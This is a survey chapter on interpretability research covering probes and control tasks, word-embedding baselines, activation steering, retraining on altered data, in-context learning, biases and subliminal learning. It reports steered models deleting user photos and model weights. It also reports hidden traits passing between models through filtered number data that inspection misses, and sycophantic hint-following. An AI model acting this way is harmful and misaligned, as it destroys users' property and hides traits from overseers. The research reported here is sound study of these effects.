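Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

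A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network could therefore have memorised most of its answers, even though it matched the linear probe on the real labels. With only 10 hidden units, it still scored 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

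Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied more on word identity in the first layer, which would explain the higher accuracy even if that layer doesn't represent grammar better.

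Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task bears little resemblance to natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

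Memorising individual names can't explain the results for Llama-2, because the test names were not in the probe's training set. The standard control task would assign each place random coordinates, which a probe couldn't predict for a new place. The control's R² would therefore be about zero, even if the probe for the real coordinates used only country membership.

A better control would shuffle the coordinates among places in the same country, which would keep country membership and destroy everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning help the model reach the right answer directly. Activations from earlier steps help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the step. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels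 among activations from the same step and trained control probes on them. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 comparisons.

### Static word embeddings as a baseline

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a different explanation, that the probes pick up associations between words. A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name in context. Barenholtz used the same names, the same split into training and test data, and the same type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark.

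Three sets of static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. These scores are well below Llama-2's but high for a method that ignores word order and context. The method works because places in the same region are mentioned alongside similar words. In one set of embeddings, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to American universities such as "purdue" and "ucla", and those of southern places to "dengue".

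Some names also include information about the location. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", to avoid reading the activations at the state's name. But "Iowa" was still in the input, and both Llama-2 and a static embedding could use it, so part of the score may be pass-through from the input.

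An average of word vectors can't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to it. These entity vectors are also static, but each represents one particular place or person. The table covers only names that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
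|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two representations can have the same R² even if one is much more precise for a typical place.

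The comparison also favours the entity vectors. The language models have to work out which place a name refers to, while each entity vector is already tied to a specific place. The vectors and the place names also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the accuracy, not as an equal competitor to the language models.

The same baseline would be useful for other studies. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered speeches and news articles in time by projecting their embeddings onto an axis that runs from early examples to late ones. As a control, they built axes from randomly chosen examples, which can rule out random noise. But static embeddings could pass the same test, because the vocabulary of the news changes over time.

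### Order within countries and centuries

A probe can reach an R² of 0.9 for coordinates without any information about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz calculated the R² from predicting that every place lies at its country's average coordinates. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. For historical figures, using only the century gave an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

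Barenholtz then measured how well each probe ordered places within their countries. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. For year of death within centuries, no correlation was above 0.14. Barenholtz concludes that the language models outperform GloVe mostly at identifying the right country or century, which richer word associations could also improve.

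The low correlations are partly due to the probe. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so predicting this part better would barely reduce the total error that the probe is trained to minimise. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a good deal of information about position within countries that the worldwide probe did not use and that averaged word vectors do not explain.

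Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States support this. Probes trained only on American places reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. State membership could account for much of that, just as country membership accounts for much of the world result, and Barenholtz did not run the static baseline on these places. But the result shows that Llama-2's activations separate locations within one country when the probe is trained only on that country.

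In a harder test, Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Every representation then predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average would have. R² for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When he left out blocks of time instead, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors were all below zero. The language models' advantage in this test is small, but it doesn't come from training the probe on other people from the same period.

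### Why months form a circle

Static embeddings learn only from which words appear together, so these statistics must contain some geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map or timeline can arise from them. Write P_ij for the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i for the frequency of word i. Their theory uses the matrix

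M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

An entry is positive if its two words appear together more often than chance predicts. Earlier work showed that common embedding methods approximately learn the main *eigenvectors* of this matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one for each word, that the matrix simply multiplies by a number λ. Patterns with a larger λ account for more of the embedding.

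Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as months, M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write c(k) for the entry for two months k apart, counting around the calendar. Now apply the matrix to a wave that rises and falls once a year:

Σ_j c(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ₁ cos(2πi/12), where λ₁ = Σ_k c(k) cos(2πk/12)

The same wave comes out, multiplied by λ₁, so it is an eigenvector. (The sine terms cancel because c is the same k months forward and k months back.) A sine wave works equally well and has the same λ₁. Together, the two waves give month m the position

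√(λ₁/6) · (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

These are 12 equally spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

Suppose c is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, down to 1/64 at six months. Then λ is 1.98 for the yearly wave, 0.98 for the wave with two cycles a year and 0.61 for the wave with three. The circle accounts for 44% of the variance that remains after subtracting the average month. The faster waves bend the circle out of a flat plane into the saddle shape that researchers had already seen in language models.

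Years don't wrap around, so their waves form an open curve. For places, the waves run across a two-dimensional map. A linear probe can recover a date by adding up waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. If the probe uses the r largest patterns, the bound on its squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places. Halving the bound takes about twice as many patterns for dates and four times as many for places.

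This could also help explain why probes fail on missing continents. A sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one range usually bends away from the line outside that range. A probe could therefore extrapolate badly even if the activations contained the exact position of every place.

Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B both matched the theory well, with some departures. The line of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" falls off the circle of months in static embeddings because it is also a verb, but Gemma moves it back when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Gemma also represents 1735 and 1835 as similar because it splits numbers into digits. The strongest pattern in its representations of US states reflects how many tokens are in each state's name. These last two patterns come from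 how the model divides text, so they are method-imposed.

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" and "beach" with "August".

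To check this explanation, they kept only the months and ten seasonal words, again without any direct link between months. The circle reappeared, but it did not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead. In their model, the seasonal pattern grows stronger with the number of seasonal words. Only 144 entries are for pairs of months, so deleting them has little effect in a large vocabulary. To remove the circle by editing the training text, an experimenter would therefore have to change far more than the sentences about months.

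The theory also weakens the contrast between superficial statistics and a map. If words for nearby places appear together more often, the statistics already have some of the shape of a map, and a model that learns them learns that shape too. A static embedding's success therefore shows that a language model's map could be real and still have come from simple word counts, without the model combining facts about distances and directions.

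### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz ran the same baseline on inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 100 sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative states, painless sensations and neutral events. In each of 25 language models, they subtracted the average activation for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls. They used the result as a "pain direction" and scored sentences by how far their activations pointed along it.

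They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control sentence. The AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models on sentences left out of the calculation. Barenholtz obtained 0.85 to 0.88 from static embeddings, compared with 0.73 for the best method based on keywords and other surface features. Most of the separation can therefore be obtained from word associations.

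The pain direction also seemed distinct from fear, with a cosine similarity of only 0.12, but this low similarity was largely a measurement artefact. The controls included sentences about fear, so subtracting them removed much of what pain and fear have in common. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. Barenholtz saw a similar rise in static embeddings, from 0.05 to 0.61 in GloVe.

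Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own baseline with static embeddings, which did not reproduce two of the language models' results. They had written short conversations in which a user mistreats the model and others in which the user is suffering. In the language models, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering. In four static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Pain directions from two differently worded sets of sentences were also more similar in the language models (cosine similarity 0.61) than in the static embeddings (0.14 to 0.30).

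In another test, Tagliabue and colleagues kept most of the words and changed the target, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Scores on the pain direction fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, which is good evidence that the direction responds to more than vocabulary. This doesn't establish that the model represents pain as its own. The researchers note that they read the activations just before the model replies, so the direction might track the pain of whoever is about to speak.

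The results for emotions are similar. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. They then computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. Using static embeddings, Barenholtz identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing, evidently because stories that avoid a word like "grief" still contain many words that usually appear near it.

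Sofroniew and colleagues also used prompts that differed in little more than a number. As the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" rose from safe to dangerous, the activations along the emotion vectors changed. It isn't obvious how an average of word vectors could distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones, and Barenholtz accepts that the baseline can't address this test.

### Changing the activations

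A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade a work came out. When they set another neuron to zero, the model became worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

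Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the change in score correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's activation had predicted the model's choices beforehand. A vector that only happened to correlate with emotional words would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

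The pain direction also affects behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues added it to three Qwen 2.5 models that they had first fine-tuned to stop denying that they have experiences. The models then pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without the direction. Random directions of the same size had a much weaker effect. But the models pressed the buttons even when doing so offered no relief, and the researchers conclude that the direction disrupts the models' avoidance of harm more than it motivates them to escape pain. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that "pain" is the right name for the direction.

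Some interventions are less convincing. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly, but the relation was already written in the sentence. Tehenan and colleagues then added the direction for a relation to the activations and counted the intervention as a success when the output contained the matching words. They concluded that the model uses a spatial representation, but a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would produce the same result.

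After reducing the activations to a few main dimensions, they also found that the direction for "above and left" was almost exactly the sum of those for "above" and "left", with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more. In the full activations, the similarity was about 0.4, so the result depends heavily on the reduction.

A model can make good use of a representation that comes from simple word statistics. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which language models use circular representations to calculate, for example, which month comes five months after November. Barenholtz argues that accurate probes are not enough to establish that language models have internal models of the world, but does not claim that they lack them. Interventions can provide the missing evidence that a model uses a representation but, like ablations, they can't show which part of the training text produced it.

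## Retraining on altered data

An experimenter can test which part of the training data produced a behaviour by changing the data and retraining the model, as in the earlier tests with surrogate data. This is the most direct test because it changes the suspected cause. Baselines, probes and ablations give only indirect evidence about the data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise considers controlled changes to the training data the strongest evidence, but notes that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost. For example, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained a language model with only 125 million parameters on several altered versions of the same text. Each run took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs. With three random seeds per version, six versions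 took up to 83,000 GPU-hours. To save money, many researchers use small models or alter only the finetuning data, the smaller dataset used to train a model further after pretraining.

### When an effect needs both the data and the architecture

A behaviour that depends on the data may also depend on the architecture. Researchers can test for this by varying both in a two-by-two design. In an example with invented numbers, one forecaster reads the last 20 daily returns of a stock, and another reads only the last one. Researchers train each forecaster once on data in which stocks that fell five days ago tend to rise today, and once on data without this pattern. The statistic is how much higher the forecasts are, in hundredths of a percentage point, for stocks that fell five days ago than for stocks that rose that day.

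| | Data with the reversal | Data without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 20 days | 10 | 0 |
| Reads 1 day | 0 | 0 |

The 10 can't be meaningfully split into a percentage from the data and a percentage from the architecture, because it appears only when the data contain the reversal and the forecaster is the 20-day one. If we start with the one-day forecaster and data without the reversal, adding the reversal changes nothing, and switching to the 20-day forecaster then adds 10, so the architecture seems to account for everything. If we switch forecasters first, the data seem to account for everything. Averaging over the two orders gives 50% each, but it would do so for any effect that needs both causes, so the 50% isn't evidence about this particular forecaster.

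The *interaction* measures how far the two causes depend on each other:

I = S(both) − S(data only) − S(architecture only) + S(neither)

The interaction here is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10, the whole effect. If the values were instead 10 with both changed, 6 with only the data changed, 4 with only the architecture changed and 0 with neither changed, the interaction would be zero, and the data would contribute 6 and the architecture 4 in either order. With values of 10, 3, 4 and 1, in the same order, the interaction is 4. The data then account for 6 of the total increase of 9 (67%) if we change them last, but only 2 (22%) if we change them first.

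Some interactions disappear on another scale. For instance, if each cause multiplies the statistic, their effects add on a logarithmic scale. But when three cells are equal and only the fourth differs, no rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove the interaction. We can still say that the 20-day forecaster would not predict the reversal if it were absent from the data, but we can't say what percentage of the predicted reversal is due to the data.

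### Pretraining on shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models do well because they learn grammar. They trained versions of RoBERTa, which learns by predicting words hidden from a text, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, shuffling the words within sentences to different degrees. In the most heavily shuffled sentences, no word kept its original position. Like the shuffled returns discussed earlier, these sentences lose their order but keep their contents, including which words occur together. The researchers then finetuned each model on unshuffled examples of several tasks. The table gives each model's accuracy on two of these tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and recognising paraphrases among sentences with nearly the same words (PAWS).

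| Pretraining | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled, keeping some groups of four words | 91.7% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Natural text, no information about position | 77.6% | 57.2% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 66.9% | 58.6% |
| None | 62.2% | 56.6% |

Over all the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling individual words lowered the average score by only 3.3 points, while drawing words at random lowered it by 18. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining came from learning which words occur together. However, they had removed word order only from pretraining, and the models could still learn it during finetuning. The model trained on natural text without position information also did much worse than the one trained on shuffled text, which is odd because word positions should have been of little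 use if shuffling had removed all the order.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that some order had survived the shuffling. RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this step. If the model splits "unbreakable" into "un", "break" and "able", the three pieces stay together in the right order, so the model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together.

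Short sentences also keep some of their order when shuffled. If every word in a three-word sentence ABC must move, the only possible orders are BCA and CAB, and each keeps one of the two original adjacent pairs. Even shuffling the pieces themselves left a weaker signal, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed this with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The models' position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

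They also trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a natural sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the original model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position information. But the first two models receive each word's position as an input, so the probe's accuracy may partly come from that input. The experiments with position vectors are better evidence that the models learned something about order from the shuffled text.

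The choice of tasks mattered too. On two further tasks, the shuffled model scored only 1.75 points below the original on average, but on a group that depended more on context, the gap was 8.1 points. One task in this group is to work out who "he" refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Without their order, the words don't show who explained the theory to whom. The original result therefore holds for the tasks Sinha and colleagues chose, but does not show that word order is unimportant in pretraining generally.

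*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses the shuffled model as a control. It reports that a probe recovers grammatical relations from the language model BERT steadily less well as the words get further apart. A simple curve fits this decline with a median R² of 0.777 for BERT. For the shuffled RoBERTa, the median is only 0.102, and the probe could not recover sentence structure at any layer. The pattern in BERT is therefore not just an artefact of the probe or the test sentences.

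Other researchers have used altered text to test whether an architecture learns natural languages more easily than artificial ones. In *Mission* (2024), GPT-2 models predicted text least well when the words in each sentence had been shuffled at random. But random shuffling makes text harder to predict for any model. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling them can add as much as 21.8 bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 bits per word. Even an ideal model could then be about 4.5 times as uncertain about each word. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using fixed reordering rules, which barely change the total information in the text.

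Results also vary between languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares natural languages with altered versions of them. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. But it learned natural text more easily than locally shuffled text in eight of nine languages, so the result also depends on the kind of alteration.

### In-context learning

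In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked whether this ability comes from the transformer architecture or from the data. They trained small networks to label a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled ones. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for the answer among the eight examples.

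Chan and colleagues called a sequence *bursty* if its ninth character had already appeared three times. Natural text is bursty too, since a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again. To test for in-context learning, they showed the networks four examples each of two unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

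Transformers learned in context only when the training data were bursty and contained many rare kinds of character. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of kinds rose from 100 to 1,600. More kinds also meant fewer examples of each, which by itself makes memorising harder. But Chan and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,600 kinds were slower to memorise labels even after the same number of examples per kind.

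They then trained two types of recurrent network, one of them an LSTM, on the bursty data with 1,600 kinds of character. These networks had as many layers and parameters as the transformer, but neither type did better than chance at any setting they tried. In-context learning in this experiment therefore depended on both the data and the architecture, much like the forecast of a five-day reversal in the invented example.

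In most experiments, networks that learned in context did not memorise labels well. Networks did both when some kinds of character were much more common than others, with each kind's frequency roughly proportional to 1/rank. Word frequencies in natural languages follow approximately the same rule, so a language model could memorise facts about common words and rely on the prompt for rare ones.

In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) tested thirteen architectures, including recurrent networks, on tasks such as fitting a line to the numbers in the prompt. Every training example was a new problem, so memorising answers did not help. All thirteen learned in context, although the recurrent networks did well only with a few settings. Recurrent networks' failure in the earlier experiment may therefore be limited to data that also allow memorising.

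In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider tested how repetition in training data affects *induction heads*, components that help a transformer copy from its context. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the model now reads "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". They trained GPT-2 models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and varied the share of passages with repeated pairs of tokens. No induction heads formed when 30% of passages had such repetitions. At higher shares, the heads became stronger as the share rose.

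Induction heads also failed to form when the model read 16 tokens or fewer at a time. Context length is a training setting, but shorter contexts contain fewer repetitions, so changing the length also changes the patterns the model can learn from. Aoyama and colleagues separated the two by varying repetition while keeping the length fixed. Selecting passages by repetition could still change their subject or style, so the additional experiments on artificial data are useful. In those experiments, whether induction heads formed again depended strongly on how often and how reliably pairs repeated.

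*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that pretraining data with many rare tasks or extreme values help a model recognise which task a prompt calls for, but make it generalise worse when data are scarce.

### Cognitive biases in language models

Language models show some of the same cognitive biases as people. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether such biases come from pretraining or finetuning. Two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each finetuned on two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination, and then tested for 32 biases. Each bias score ranges from −1 to 1 and compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to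 a prompt designed to trigger the bias.

Itzhak and colleagues then tested how well different groupings of the models matched their biases. They used a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by finetuning data and 0.014 at random. They concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining scored highest, but 0.104 is still low. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same pretraining. For finetuning data, the difference was about 4%.

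Some individual biases look more like an interaction between pretraining and finetuning. One is the effect of a conclusion's believability on how a model judges a valid argument. Before finetuning, neither model showed much of this bias, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After each model's original finetuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the finetuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The pretrained model seems to determine the direction of this bias, but the bias hardly appears without finetuning.

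"Pretraining" also covers more than training text here, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture. Itzhak and colleagues saw the same grouping in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which are the same size but also differ in more than their data. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes cognitive biases to three sources. Human text contains them, the way transformers process word order can produce biases about order, and training on human ratings can amplify them.

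Two studies disagree about whether pretrained models are biased by hints such as "I think the answer is B." *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow such hints, and that training them to be assistants strengthened the internal direction associated with the bias three- to fivefold. But Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most pretrained models do follow hints in plain text, using largely the same few components for several kinds of hint. Finetuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints activated these components in chat format too.

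The studies may disagree partly because of the prompt format, which is part of the test inputs X. A pretrained model that ignores hints in a chat could still have learned to follow them from its training text. The two training stages are also becoming harder to tell apart. The first of these studies notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. A pretrained model can therefore pick up habits from assistants before anyone trains it as an assistant.

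### Subliminal learning

A model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then finetune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining outputs. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before finetuning.

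According to the later papers, Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. They explained it with the effect of training on the weights, and a simplified version shows why a shared starting point would help. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ those of a teacher finetuned to have the trait. If δ is small, their outputs on any prompt differ by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student reduces half the squared difference by one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, its weights change by

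Δθ = ηJ′Jδ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ′Δθ = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompt, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher or leaves the overlap at zero. A student with different starting weights also has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait, since δ may include many other changes.

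Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The directions also seem specific to each model, since adding the OLMo direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

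Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what teacher and student need to share. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their starting weights or in the order of their training text. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, and how much more likely these students were to name it than their own controls were.

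| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

19% is far above chance, so neither property is necessary, but the effect is much stronger when the models share both. In the first column, the interaction is 97 − 47 − 16 + 19 = 53 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer between models of different sizes and architectures, though it was usually weak.

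A teacher's ability to pass on a trait and a student's ability to acquire it developed separately during pretraining. When Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining, the strength of transfer was roughly one number for the teacher multiplied by one for the student, adjusted for how close the two stages were. This formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models. If either number is near zero, little transfers, so the training data may contain a signal even when transfer fails.

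The source of the trait is easy to miss when inspecting the data. A search for "cat" finds nothing, because the filter has removed every word. To test how much the number frequencies matter, Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched the biased teacher's frequencies for the first number in each answer. In Pythia, students trained on these lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. An analyst who compared the frequencies with those from an unbiased teacher might notice a difference, but would have no obvious way to connect it to a particular animal. Training one student on the biased teacher's numbers and another on an unbiased teacher's numbers reveals the connection.

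Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they finetuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did see transfer after finetuning all the weights of Pythia, so LoRA is not always necessary, and a negative result under one set of training conditions may not hold under another.

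### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used small models, and the same kind of alteration can have different effects in other models. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the artificial number lists preserved only 5% to 36% of the subliminal effect. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, in which shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect. Size may explain some of this difference, but the larger models had also received assistant training, and shuffling differs slightly from drawing new numbers.

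Subliminal learning also occurs in larger models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The skill did not transfer to a student from another model family, Nemotron, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Aoyama and colleagues found one relationship that does hold across sizes. If B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is their length in tokens, induction heads form after approximately

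U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

steps, where T is a constant. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. It predicts when the heads form, however, and the experiments on whether they form at all used only the 50-million-parameter model.

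## Language-model traders whose training data cannot be altered

Outsiders can't retrain a model whose developer keeps the weights and training data private, and retraining a large open model usually costs too much. They can still change the prompt, the setting in which the model acts, and the choice of model. The prompt and the setting belong to the test inputs X, while switching models usually changes A and D together. These experiments can therefore show a good deal about the effects of X but much less about where a model's habits came from.

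### Fourteen models in a simulated stock market

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let language models trade with each other in a market that Vernon Smith and colleagues designed for human subjects in 1988. In one set of markets, 20 copies of the same model trade for 20 rounds. Each copy starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earns 5% and a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. In the last round, a share therefore brings in 0.7 + 14 = 14.7 on average, which is worth 14.7/1.05 = 14 at the start of the round. The same calculation applies to every earlier round, so a share is always worth 14, and Ouyang and Sui state this in the prompt.

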